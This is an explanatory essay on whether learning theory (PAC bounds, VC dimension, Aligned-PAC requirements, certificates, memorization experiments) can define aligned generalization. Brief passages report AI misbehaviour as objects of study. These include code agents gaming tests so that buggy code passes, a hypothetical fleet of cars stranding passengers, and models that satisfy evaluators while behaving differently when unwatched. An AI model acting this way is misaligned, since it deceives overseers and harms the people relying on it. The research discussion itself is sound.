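# Whether statistical learning theory can ground definitions of aligned generalization

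## What learning theory guarantees, and what a definition of aligned generalization would need

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from examples. Its central question is when a rule that does well on a limited sample will also do well on unseen data. The field began in Russia in the 1960s. According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), its purpose was as much philosophical as practical, because it was also an attempt to work out what allows us to draw valid conclusions from empirical data.

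Developers train AI systems on some situations and release them into others. Aligned generalization means that a system behaves as its designers intended in situations not seen in training, rather than merely scoring well on the training objective. It is an open question whether statistical learning theory can supply the formal language for defining this property. Answering it first requires knowing what the theory guarantees.

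### The vocabulary

Suppose a team wants a program that labels photographs "cow" or "no cow". The *distribution* assigns a probability to every pair of picture and correct label the program might meet. Here it might describe the pictures that cameras on grassy farms take over a year. The team sees only a *sample* from the distribution, say 10,000 of those pictures, each drawn independently of the others. Independence is an assumption, and it can fail. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention drug discovery, where chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random draw from any distribution.

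A *loss* assigns a number to each mistake. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but some mistakes can have a higher loss than others. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner. A missed fire costs the owner the house, and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for calling out the fire brigade.

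*Risk* is the expected loss over the distribution. With 0-or-1 loss, a detector that mislabels 3% of all farm pictures has a risk of 0.03. If it mislabels 1% of the pictures in its training sample, its *generalization gap* (risk minus average training loss) is 0.02. A small gap means only that the training loss is close to the risk, and both can be high. A detector that mislabels half of its training sample and half of all other farm pictures has a gap of zero.

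The last term is the *hypothesis class*, the set of functions that a learning algorithm can output. For a neural network of a given design, it contains the functions produced by every possible setting of the weights.

### Testing one finished model

The easiest case comes after training is over. Somebody hands the team a finished model, and they want to know its risk to within one percentage point (ε = 0.01), accepting a 5% chance that an unlucky test sample misleads them (δ = 0.05). They draw n fresh examples, run the model on each, and average the losses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, limits how often this average strays from the truth:

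P(|measured loss − risk| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). With the team's numbers, n is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 examples.

No term in this formula describes the model, so the answer is 18,445 examples whether the model is a cut-off on a single number or a network with a trillion weights. Once the model is fixed, the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong equals its risk, just as a biased coin has a fixed probability of coming up heads. Seldin treats the problem as estimating a coin's bias from a series of tosses.

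It does matter whether the choice of model depended on the test examples. Seldin describes how easily this happens. A team tests one model, dislikes the result, tries another method, and keeps whichever has the lower test loss. They still call the data a test set, but they have used it to choose a model, so the winner's score is biased. They can correct for this by accounting for the number of candidates. A team that picks the best of 100 models on one test set needs about 41,500 examples to estimate the winner's loss as accurately as 18,445 examples did for a single model.

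The 5% is the chance, before anyone draws the sample, of drawing a misleading one. It is easy to misread as the probability that this particular model is bad, given that it passed.

### Covering everything the learner might have returned

Training selects a classifier, usually from an enormous number of candidates, so the coin argument does not apply to the loss on the training sample. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an extreme case. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below one half and +1 from there up. A classifier stores all its training examples, then returns the stored label for any stored input and +1 for everything else. Its training loss is zero, but its risk is one half, the same as guessing.

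The standard remedy is to pay in advance for every function that the learner might have picked. If the class contains M functions, each has its own small chance of looking better or worse on the sample than it really is. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is no larger than the sum of the M separate chances (the "union bound"). Hoeffding's expression therefore picks up a factor of M, and the sample size becomes

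n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

If M = 2^1000, the number of functions that 1,000 bits can distinguish, then n is about 3.48 million, or about 189 times the figure for a single model. That increase is modest given that M has 302 digits, because n depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Each doubling of the class requires another 3,466 examples.

With this many examples, the team gets *uniform convergence*, which means that, with probability at least 0.95, the training loss is within 0.01 of the risk for all 2^1000 functions at once. This guarantee therefore covers whichever function the learner returned, however the learner chose it.

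A *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct") concerns the learner. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the framework in 1984. For any distribution, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, the function that the learner returns has a risk within ε of some target. In the *realizable* version, the class contains a function with zero risk, so the target is zero. For example, when predicting exam results from homework grades, some cut-off might perfectly separate future passes from future fails. The *agnostic* version drops that assumption. If some students fail while others with lower homework grades pass, no cut-off is perfect, and the target is the risk of the best one.

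Uniform convergence implies the agnostic guarantee. Suppose the learner returns the function with the lowest training loss. Its risk is at most its training loss plus 0.01. Its training loss is no higher than that of the best function in the class, which is at most the best function's risk plus 0.01. So with the 3.48 million examples, the learner's risk is within 0.02 of the lowest risk in the class.

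Most classes that people care about are infinite, so counting their members doesn't help. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead measured a class by how it can label finite sets of points. The *VC dimension*, named after them, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but can't split any set of four points in all sixteen. The number of adjustable parameters would be a poor substitute for this measure. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) gives the standard counterexample: the sine curves sin(αx) have one adjustable parameter but an infinite VC dimension.

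For yes-or-no classification, the field's central theorem shows that a class is learnable in the agnostic PAC sense exactly when it has uniform convergence, which holds exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to (VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The constants hidden in "in proportion" can be large enough to matter. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives one formula for a fixed classifier and another for the whole class of linear classifiers. With the same 18,445 examples and δ = 0.05, the fixed-classifier formula adds 0.9 percentage points to the measured error, while the formula for the class adds 12.4 points, even for straight lines in the plane. The formula for the class is deliberately conservative. But the fixed-classifier formula is not automatically valid when the same sample both trains and tests the classifier, so a team without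 fresh data cannot simply use the smaller number.

*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each example, treat the results as labels, find the function in the class that agrees with them best, and average the agreement over many rounds. A class with a single function scores 0, since one function matches coin tosses no better than chance. A class that can reproduce every labelling scores 1. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) relies on the link to generalization: if the score shrinks to zero as the sample grows, uniform convergence follows. Unlike the VC dimension, the score depends on the distribution at hand, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf report that it usually gives much sharper bounds. (It also became awkward for the theory once experimenters trained deep networks on random labels and the networks fitted them.)

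### What the guarantee takes as given

Every result so far concerns one loss and one distribution, which somebody has to choose. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) start from this point in *Alignment via Generalization*, which proposes a PAC-style account of alignment. A PAC guarantee links performance on sampled examples to expected performance under the same loss and distribution. It does not establish that a low expected loss achieves what the designers wanted.

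Their example, which they did not run as an experiment, is a cow detector. If it is trained and tested on cows in grassy fields, it may come to rely on the grass, in which case it fails on a cow standing on sand.

Suppose the detector errs on 1% of 18,445 fresh farm pictures. By Hoeffding's inequality, the team can conclude at the 95% level that the detector's risk on farm pictures is at most 2%. That conclusion can be correct even if the detector misses every cow on a beach. Ten million more farm pictures would shrink the margin of error but would not show how the detector performs on beaches. The designers wanted it to recognize cows, and it learned to recognize something closer to "large animal on a green background". It therefore generalizes in the sense of learning theory without generalizing as intended.

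The beach is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those it is used in. A badly chosen loss can do similar damage without any shift. In Seldin's fire alarm example, if a fire breaks out on one day in 10,000, an alarm that never rings is wrong on 0.01% of days. An alarm that catches every fire but also rings falsely on 1% of days is wrong about a hundred times as often, so a learner that minimizes the plain error rate selects the silent one. But at Seldin's prices, the silent alarm costs its owner an average of 300 kroner a day, compared with 20 for the noisy one.

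Sterkenburg points out that learning theory's central theorem is a piece of mathematics, and that what it implies for a real problem depends on how well the assumption of independent sampling fits the facts and how well the error function fits the goal.

For some tasks, the criterion and the aim are identical. One example is proving a precisely stated theorem, with a sound proof checker judging the result. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat this case as exceptional. "Drive safely and comfortably" is a more typical aim, and nobody knows how to specify it fully as a loss.

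A definition of aligned generalization has to specify what a PAC guarantee leaves to the user: which situations count, what behaviour is intended in them, and how much failure is acceptable. Learning theory represents these as a distribution, a loss, and a tolerance. Much of the disagreement is about how much these formal terms contribute to such a definition.

### Definition, certification and prediction

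A theory of aligned generalization could serve three purposes, and arguments on the subject go wrong when they conflate them. *Definition* is stating exactly what aligned generalization is. *Certification* is checking that a finished model has this property. *Prediction* is saying in advance that a training procedure will produce a model that has it.

For the cow detector, a definition might be "a risk of at most 2% on pictures from any terrain where the owner's cattle graze, with each terrain counted separately". To certify a detector, the team would draw fresh pictures from each terrain and apply the fixed-model bound. A prediction would be a claim, made before training, that this network, trained this way on these pictures, will meet the standard.

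The 18,445-example test is a form of certification, while PAC learnability is a form of prediction because it concerns what a learner will return from a sample it has not yet received. Sterkenburg draws a similar distinction. He argues that the learning guarantees show that a method is reliable but, strictly speaking, leave open what one may infer about the particular function it selected, and that assessing a learned model is a separate aim. Both the test and PAC learnability require someone to have already stated what the designers intended.

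A theory can do one of these jobs and fail at another. *VC Theory Overview*, a forum post that explains the theory to readers interested in alignment, concedes that the theory does not provide an understanding of *inductive bias* in neural networks, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the data. This is a serious gap in prediction, but it does not weaken the test of a finished model, because that test does not depend on why the model came out as it did. We can also define a standard without being able to certify that a model meets it. "Never fails on any input" is a clear standard, but passing a random sample of inputs does not establish it when there are too many to check one by one.

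A theory *grounds* a definition when it supplies exact terms for stating the property and results that connect the property to things people can build or check. Complexity theory did this for cryptography, where a scheme counts as secure if every attacker with feasible computing power has at most a negligible chance of breaking it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would build a definition of alignment on PAC learning, extended from unseen examples to unseen requirements. Sceptics doubt that the theory is a sound basis for definitions, because it cannot explain why deep networks generalize well even though they can memorize anything. Other researchers would base the definition on a different learning theory. Some favour PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the risk of a distribution over models according to how far it has moved from a prior chosen before the data arrived. Some favour singular learning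 theory, in which the geometry of the loss around a solution determines the solution's effective complexity. Others want a learning theory of agents centred on regret, the reward an agent loses while it learns compared with the best available policy.

These positions differ on whether a definition needs a theory that explains generalization, whether a guarantee tied to one distribution has any bearing on deployment, and whether guarantees about averages can cover rare or hidden failures.

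## The case for defining alignment as generalization across requirements

No single loss captures "drive safely and comfortably", but people can write a long list of narrower demands, such as coming to a full stop at stop signs. *Alignment via Generalization*, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua published in October 2026, turns such a list into a learning problem. A model trains on some of the demands, and the question is whether it also meets demands it did not train on. They call the framework *Aligned-PAC learning*.

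Both are computer scientists, and they have a commercial interest in the problem because they founded doubleAI, a start-up whose agents write code. Shashua said in a Globes interview, *Approaching super-intelligence*, that outside mathematics AI looks for shortcuts wherever the goal people intend differs from the goal they gave the computer. He said the resulting code passes its tests but is full of bugs.

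### Requirements as data

The basic object is a *proxy*, which represents one requirement as a triple (ℓ, D, τ) of a loss ℓ, a distribution of examples D and the highest loss τ that the designers will accept. For example, the requirement "hit the obstacle in at most 2% of hazardous situations" has a loss of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a distribution containing only hazardous situations, and a threshold of 0.02.

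Above the individual requirements sits a second distribution, T, which gives each of them a weight. The learner's goal is to find the model h that minimizes

P over (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T of [ expected loss of h on D > τ ]

The score is the probability that the model violates a requirement drawn at random. A model with a score of 0.03 violates requirements that make up 3% of the total weight.

Ordinary PAC learning is the special case in which T puts all its weight on one triple and the expected loss replaces the pass/fail verdict. The threshold is then unused, leaving only the risk on one distribution.

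The thresholds matter because a low average loss can hide a serious failure. Suppose a self-driving car learns by imitating human drivers. On a wide road, humans drive a little to the left or right, and a model can always lower its average loss slightly by matching that spread more exactly. Hazards are rare, so a 50% chance of hitting one adds very little to the average loss.

Suppose hazards make up one in 10,000 driving situations, and model A has a loss of 0.10 on routine driving and 0.50 on hazards, while model B has losses of 0.11 and 0.01. Over all driving, A's average loss is 0.100 and B's is 0.110, so a learner that minimizes average loss selects A, even though A hits half of the obstacles in its path.

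The designers can split the task into two requirements, a routine loss of at most 0.12 and a hazard loss of at most 0.02. Both models meet the first, but only B meets the second. A's extra precision on wide roads can't make up for failing the hazard requirement, because a model gets no extra credit for going further below a threshold. The designers can also give the hazard requirement half the total weight, however rare hazards are on real roads.

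Defining alignment as generalization across requirements still involves averaging, because each requirement averages over its own distribution. If children stepping out from behind buses make up 1% of the hazard distribution, a car can hit every one of them and still meet the 2% failure threshold. A separate requirement for these children would address this, but only if someone anticipates the need for it.

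A learner now samples at two levels, so there are two measures of how much data it needs. *Sample complexity* is the total number of examples it needs, and *proxy complexity* is the number of requirements it needs to see.

### Measuring how far training success misleads

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure how much a trained model's performance on the training requirements overstates its performance on the rest. They score each requirement by its squared violation, which is zero if the model meets the threshold and the square of the excess otherwise. The *mis-alignment gap* is the average score over T minus the average score over the training requirements. A model that meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 0.1 on every other one has a gap of about 0.01, provided the training requirements carry little of T's weight. As with the generalization gap, a small value alone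 doesn't show that the model performs well.

The simple way to estimate the gap is to draw N fresh requirements from T, pick N from the training list, test the model on k fresh examples of each, and subtract one average from the other. To get within ε of the true gap with probability 1−δ, it is enough to take

N = 8·ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples. An ε of 0.01 isn't strict, since the model that violated every unseen threshold by 0.1 also had a gap of 0.01.

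The number of examples per requirement has to grow because small samples bias the score. If a requirement has a threshold of one half and the model's true failure rate is exactly one half, the true violation is zero. But a sample with a failure rate above one half adds a violation that samples below one half cannot offset. With k examples per requirement, the measured score therefore averages 1/(8k) instead of zero. Testing more requirements makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

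Their second estimator uses more examples for some requirements than for others. It scores many requirements on one example each, then estimates how the average score changes when the number of examples per requirement goes from one to two, from two to four, and so on. To estimate each change, it scores a batch of examples, scores each half of the batch, and subtracts the average of the two half-batch scores from the whole-batch score. Most of the noise cancels because the halves contain the same examples as the whole. These differences also vary less as the batches grow, so only a few requirements need large batches. Adding the estimated changes to the initial one-example average gives an estimate of the average score at the largest batch size. The total number of examples then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³.

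No estimator can beat that rate in the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove this by reducing the problem to telling a fair coin from a slightly unfair one. The limit applies to requirements as well as examples, and it holds even if the evaluator knows the model's exact score on each requirement tested. So past some point, adding examples per requirement can't replace testing more requirements.

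Despite its improved rate, the multilevel estimator needs more examples than the simple one at moderate accuracies. With the constants in the proof, it needs about 440 million examples at ε = 0.01, six times as many as the simple estimator. It needs fewer only when ε is below about 0.0015, though tighter constants may well exist.

### The margin certificate

A team that only wants to know whether a model is good enough needs far less. It fixes the model, draws n requirements from T and k fresh examples for each, and accepts the model only if its average loss on every requirement is within the threshold.

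Say the team will tolerate violations of more than γ = 0.1 on at most ε = 1% of requirements, and accepts a δ = 5% chance of passing a model that is worse than this. The theorem gives

k = ln 2 / (2γ²) = 34.7, so 35 examples per requirement

n = 2·ln(1/δ) / ε = 599.1, so 600 requirements

That is 21,000 examples in all, whatever the size of the model.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a model that violates a requirement by more than 0.1 passes a 35-example test of it at most exp(−0.7), or 49.7%, of the time. If the model violates more than 1% of requirements this badly, each randomly drawn requirement has a more than 0.5% chance of producing a failed test. The probability that the model passes all 600 tests is then below exp(−3.02), or 4.9%. The individual tests can be this unreliable because a single failure is enough to reject the model.

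A pass supports the claim that the model violates at most 1% of the requirements in T by more than 0.1. As in the test of a single model, the 5% applies to the procedure rather than to the particular model.

A margin of 0.1 is wide for some requirements. If the threshold for collisions is 2%, colliding in 11% of hazards does not count as a violation. The certificate also treats all kinds of failure alike, so the 1% of requirements it does not cover could include the most important one.

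Failing the test does not show that a model is bad, either. Imagine that all 600 requirements cap collisions at 2%, each for a different kind of hazard, and that the car collides in 1% of cases, half the allowed rate. Each requirement is tested on 35 examples, so a single collision gives a rate of 2.9% and fails that requirement. Over all 21,000 examples the car would collide about 210 times, so it has practically no chance of passing the test.

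A smaller margin helps with both problems but requires more examples. With γ = 0.01, each requirement needs 3,466 examples, about 2.08 million in total. Under the certificate, any collision rate above 3% is then a violation, and the car with a 1% rate passes all 600 requirements with a probability above 99.9%.

As with any test set, developers who repair a model by studying its failures need a fresh draw of requirements for the next attempt.

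### Training a model to meet the requirements

The certificate works on a model that somebody else has produced. For producing one, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose *proxy-boosting*. Minimizing the average loss over all requirements would bring back the problem with models A and B. Gradient descent on the pass/fail objective does not work either, because a verdict that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope to follow. So they wrap ordinary training in an outer loop:

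1. Give the n training requirements equal weight, and train a model to minimize the weighted average of their losses.
2. Test that model on fresh examples from every requirement (one each is enough).
3. Multiply each requirement's weight by exp(η × observed excess over the threshold), where η is a learning rate, rescale the weights to sum to 1, and train again.

After B rounds, the method outputs all B models, and the system picks one at random for each drive. This works because a requirement that the models keep violating gains weight exponentially, until no model can do well on the weighted average while violating it.

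The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that some single model meets practically every requirement with slack γ. The second is that the training step returns, in every round, a model whose true weighted loss is within ξ of the best possible, with ξ smaller than γ. Theorists call such an idealized subroutine an *oracle*. If ρ = γ − ξ, then B = 32·ln((n+1)/δ) / ρ² rounds are enough to bring the collection's expected loss below the threshold by a margin on every training requirement.

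At ρ = 0.1, with 600 requirements and δ = 0.05, B is 30,062. Each round is a separate training problem, so nobody will run this on a large model as it stands. The guarantee depends mostly on the oracle, which the paper calls an assumption about the learning procedure. It does not claim that gradient descent always finds a global optimum. The guarantee covers the average over the collection, not each member, so if the collection meets a 2% limit on collisions, one model in a hundred could still crash in every hazard.

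The theorem stops at the training requirements. Whether the collection meets any others is a matter for the certificate.

### Where the ideas come from

Two of the same people had tried to define alignment six years earlier. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) based their definition on a *verifier*, a function that returns 1 if a sequence of world states is acceptable to humans and 0 if it is catastrophic. A reward function counts as aligned if every policy that nearly maximizes it produces acceptable sequences with probability at least 1−δ. They noted that adding a huge penalty for catastrophic sequences would align almost any reward function, if someone could write the verifier as a computer program.

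They thought this definition too broad. Under it, if safe self-driving cars put drivers out of work and unrest follows, the cars count as misaligned, although the same could happen with any new technology. So they separated two kinds of misalignment. In the *strategic* kind, the learner changes the world as part of optimizing its reward. Their example is a fleet of cars rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving at the legal speed and driving smoothly. One day all the cars stop, wait for their confused passengers to step out, lock the doors and drive off. In the *agnostic* kind, the harm comes later as a side effect, as when a film recommender that only predicted tastes led to binge viewing.

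Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then proved that learning from a fixed set of data is never strategic, because the verifier sees only which situations occur, and a classifier's answers do not affect which examples appear. This makes the result weaker than it sounds, since a program that misses every tumour on a scan also counts as non-strategic. The 2026 framework does not distinguish strategic from non-strategic behaviour, and treats the cow detector's failure on sand as an alignment problem like any other.

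The 2020 paper also contains an early form of the certificate. If a policy runs in a simulator and a human approves all of ln(1/ν)/δ random sequences, then with probability 1−ν the policy is acceptable in at least a fraction 1−δ of cases. With δ = 1% and ν = 5%, that takes 300 sequences. The margin certificate takes 600 requirements at the same figures, because it treats a 35-example test as having only an even chance of detecting a violation, while the 2020 theorem assumes that the human judge is always right. The 2020 paper questions that assumption. A chatbot rewarded for making people happy might slowly make them less intelligent, and a person reading the transcripts would not notice. The paper calls this "the matrix problem" and leaves it open. A requirement in the newer framework has the same weakness whenever its loss comes from human judgement.

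The idea of separate limits on bad behaviour has other sources. In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, described what they called Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user supplies a measure g of some undesirable behaviour, scaled so that values above zero are unacceptable. The algorithm a, given data D, must satisfy

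Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm splits the data into two parts, using one to choose a candidate and the other only to test it. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues tried this on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95%. In a second experiment, on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, a standard algorithm learned how much insulin to give before meals. Its reward penalized low blood sugar, yet it often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. This is some evidence for preferring limits to penalties,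 though the comparison covers only one baseline in one simulator.

*Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) supplied the matching learning theory. Its learner minimizes a main loss subject to constraints. Each constraint has its own loss, distribution and threshold, so it is formally equivalent to a proxy. The paper proves that a class of functions is learnable under such constraints exactly when it is learnable without them. The number of examples needed per constraint grows at the same rate as in ordinary PAC learning, so the constraints require little extra data. However, they can add a great deal of computation, because finding even one neural network that satisfies all of them may be hard.

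Chamon and Ribeiro also explain the problem with penalties. When a designer adds a penalty for each violation to the main loss, the classical guarantees apply to the sum, and a low sum does not show that the model meets any particular requirement. They allow both constraints that must hold on average and pointwise constraints, which must hold at nearly every input. *Everywhere Learning* addresses the pointwise kind.

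In both of these frameworks, the user supplies a fixed list of requirements, and the guarantee covers only that list. Thomas and colleagues state that theirs does not deal with undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua try to overcome this limitation by treating the list as a sample from a larger population of requirements, so that success on it can be evidence about untested requirements. They credit Jonathan Baxter with sampling both tasks and examples in 2000, but his learner could produce a different function for each task, while theirs must satisfy every requirement with a single function.

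### What the list is a sample of

No one seems to have published a reply to the paper as of 7 October 2026. The main objections come from the paper itself, and earlier and related work sharpens several of them.

They state that all of their guarantees are relative to T. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example that shows how serious this limitation is. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. It may have learned the difference between cats and dogs, or it may have learned a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. Aaronson and his co-authors use the example against ordinary generalization bounds, but it applies equally to generalization across requirements. If every requirement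 in T uses photographs with a red pixel, a network that learned either rule will pass any number of unseen requirements from T.

The certificate also assumes independent random draws from T, but a list that engineers wrote by hand is not a random sample, like the compounds that chemists pick for testing. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes experiments that cover ten kinds of alignment failure, and notes that many such failures, including deception, already have public benchmarks. This is close to a family of proxies in practice. But even if someone had drawn those ten at random from T and measured each one without error, a model that passed all ten could still violate up to 26% of the requirements in T, at the 95% confidence level.

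Drawing more requirements helps less if they resemble each other. If 99% of T consists of variations on stopping at stop signs, a sample of 600 will contain about six requirements about anything else. A kind of requirement that makes up 0.1% of T has a 55% chance of not appearing in the sample. The certificate remains true in these cases, but it mostly covers behavior at stop signs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that near-duplicates may leave important parts of the task unspecified. They call diversity and coverage central to applying the framework, but they offer no way to measure either.

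They suggest having an AI agent write enough requirements. Given a description of the intended behaviour, the agent would propose demands, build example distributions and set thresholds. It could also study the failures of candidate models to find what is missing. A fixed generator with independent randomness would at least make the draws independent. An agent that adapts to the model's failures would probably find more useful requirements, but the theorems do not cover that case.

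The paper warns that such a generator may share blind spots with the learner. If neither can recognize a certain hazard, no requirement about it enters T, and the model passes. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post with a similar informal proposal, objected that a program that could reliably produce new situations together with the right action in each could do the acting itself. If its output is sloppy, the commenter added, training on it is much less useful. This objection seems too strong against testing, because judging an action is often easier than choosing one. It has more force against using generated requirements for training.

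Unseen requirements are also better at detecting some faults than others. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the main obstacle is not overfitting, in which an AI system misunderstands what its supervisors want. Holding back some requirements is a good test for overfitting, but a model that understands what its evaluators are looking for would meet the unseen requirements too, however it behaves when nobody is checking. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have a partial reply, since success on fresh requirements takes more than exploiting the quirks of the training ones. That reply covers only behaviour that some requirement in T would test.

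Someone then has to decide what goes into T and with what weight. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* asks, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" and points out that the interests of AI executives differ from those of American workers and of people in poorer countries. In the driving example, the weights determine how much a pedestrian's safety counts against a passenger's time. Aligned-PAC learning can represent the chosen requirements and weights but gives no procedure for choosing them. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) starts by giving each member of a society a utility function. It then uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, to define what a policy should maximize. This makes the choice explicit, although someone still has to pick the rule for combining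 preferences.

None of this is specific to learning theory. Any definition of "as intended" needs someone to state the intention, and outsiders can at least read and dispute a list of requirements with thresholds and weights. The commentary's own remedy, confining models to clearly defined domains with metrics that are simpler and harder to game, would also make T easier to write.

### How many requirements a learner needs

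It is still unknown how many requirements a model must train on before success on them carries over to the rest, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua identify as the principal problem. The certificate doesn't require an answer because it is based on evaluating a finished model, but a theory that predicts aligned generalization from the training procedure does.

They mention an elementary answer for a finite class of functions, if someone can measure the loss on each requirement exactly. It is the union-bound formula with requirements in place of examples. For a class of 2^1000 functions and the same tolerances as before, the 3.48 million examples become 3.48 million requirements. Loosening ε from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces this to about 34,800, which is still a lot of requirements to write, and neural networks have far more than 1,000 bits of parameters.

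Pretraining on large amounts of text might reduce the number of requirements needed, because a model that already has the relevant concepts would only need enough requirements to pick out the right one. Commenters debated this under *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a post that summarizes formal lower bounds on the difficulty of alignment. One side held that the lower bound applies whether the information arrives during pretraining or afterwards. The other side agreed but replied that 30 trillion tokens carry roughly 10^15 bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. If the second side is right, the information that is hard to obtain is what only people can supply, and nobody has worked out how much of that a pretrained model needs.

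Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave the general theory for later work. They expect expressive models to be the hard case, because existing complexity measures are often too loose to explain even how neural networks generalize from ordinary examples.

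## The objection from deep networks that can memorize anything

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat the generalization of deep networks as a problem for later work, but sceptics see it as a reason to look elsewhere for definitions. Going from farm pictures to more farm pictures is the easy case, because the loss and the distribution stay the same. The sceptics argue that if learning theory cannot explain why networks succeed even in that case, it is a poor basis for saying how a system should behave in situations that nobody sampled. A definition based on learning theory could be exact and still not help anyone build a system that meets it.

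The argument rests largely on experiments from 2016, in which networks learned labels that contained nothing to learn.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers with a random label on every picture. A picture of a frog might be labeled "truck" throughout training. Since the labels have no connection to the pictures, a network can get them all right only by memorizing them.

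They used two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, plus 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two well-known designs that scan a picture with learned filters, along with plainer networks that had one or three hidden layers of 512 units. On ImageNet they trained the full-size Inception V3. They trained every network with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples, and did not retune it for the random labels.

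The table gives accuracies in percent, with weight decay, dropout and data augmentation all switched off.

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
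| Three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3 (ImageNet) | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The small Inception network made no training errors on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. Its generalization gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels, where its test accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. The network, its size and the training method were the same in both cases, and training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer.

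Zhang and colleagues then left the labels alone and shuffled the pixels of the images, first in the same way for every image and then differently for each. Finally, they replaced the pixels with random noise. The networks still fitted the training set. When the researchers instead randomized only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share randomized. The networks must have learned from the correct labels while memorizing the random ones.

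The textbook explanation for good generalization in such large models is *regularization*, meaning any device that steers training away from complicated solutions. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the pictures. These devices help. With random cropping and weight decay, the small Inception's test accuracy rises from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet the full set raises it from 59.80% to 77.84%. But 59.80% is already about 600 times better than guessing, so regularization cannot be the main reason that the network generalizes. Nor does it reliably prevent memorization, since Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay switched on. (The small AlexNet was an exception. With weight decay, it failed to fit random labels.)

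A theorem in the same paper shows that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorize any labelling of n examples with d inputs each. The construction reduces each example to a single, distinct number and sorts the examples by that number. It then gives each example a hidden unit whose threshold lies just below the example's number. The first example activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on, so one can solve for the output weights one at a time. For CIFAR-10, with the images cropped as in the experiments, 102,352 weights are enough. The small Inception has a different design and 16 times as many weights.

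### Why the uniform bound becomes vacuous

The random-label experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity, the score for fitting coin tosses. A class that can fit any labelling has the maximum score, 1. For problems with two labels, a standard bound that holds with probability at least 1−δ is

risk ≤ training loss + Rademacher complexity + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With no training errors, a complexity of 1, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0 + 1 + 0.005, so the error rate is at most 100.5%. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*, because it is true but rules nothing out. The experiment had ten labels instead of two, but Zhang and colleagues expect the same result with two.

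The bound is this loose because the class contains terrible functions as well as good ones. Suppose someone trained the small Inception on the 50,000 correctly labelled images together with the 10,000 test images, all wrongly labelled. It memorizes so easily that it would probably fit all 60,000, and it would then make no errors on the original training set and get every test image wrong. Uniform convergence covers every function in the class, including those nobody would train a network to learn, so the bound must hold for this one too.

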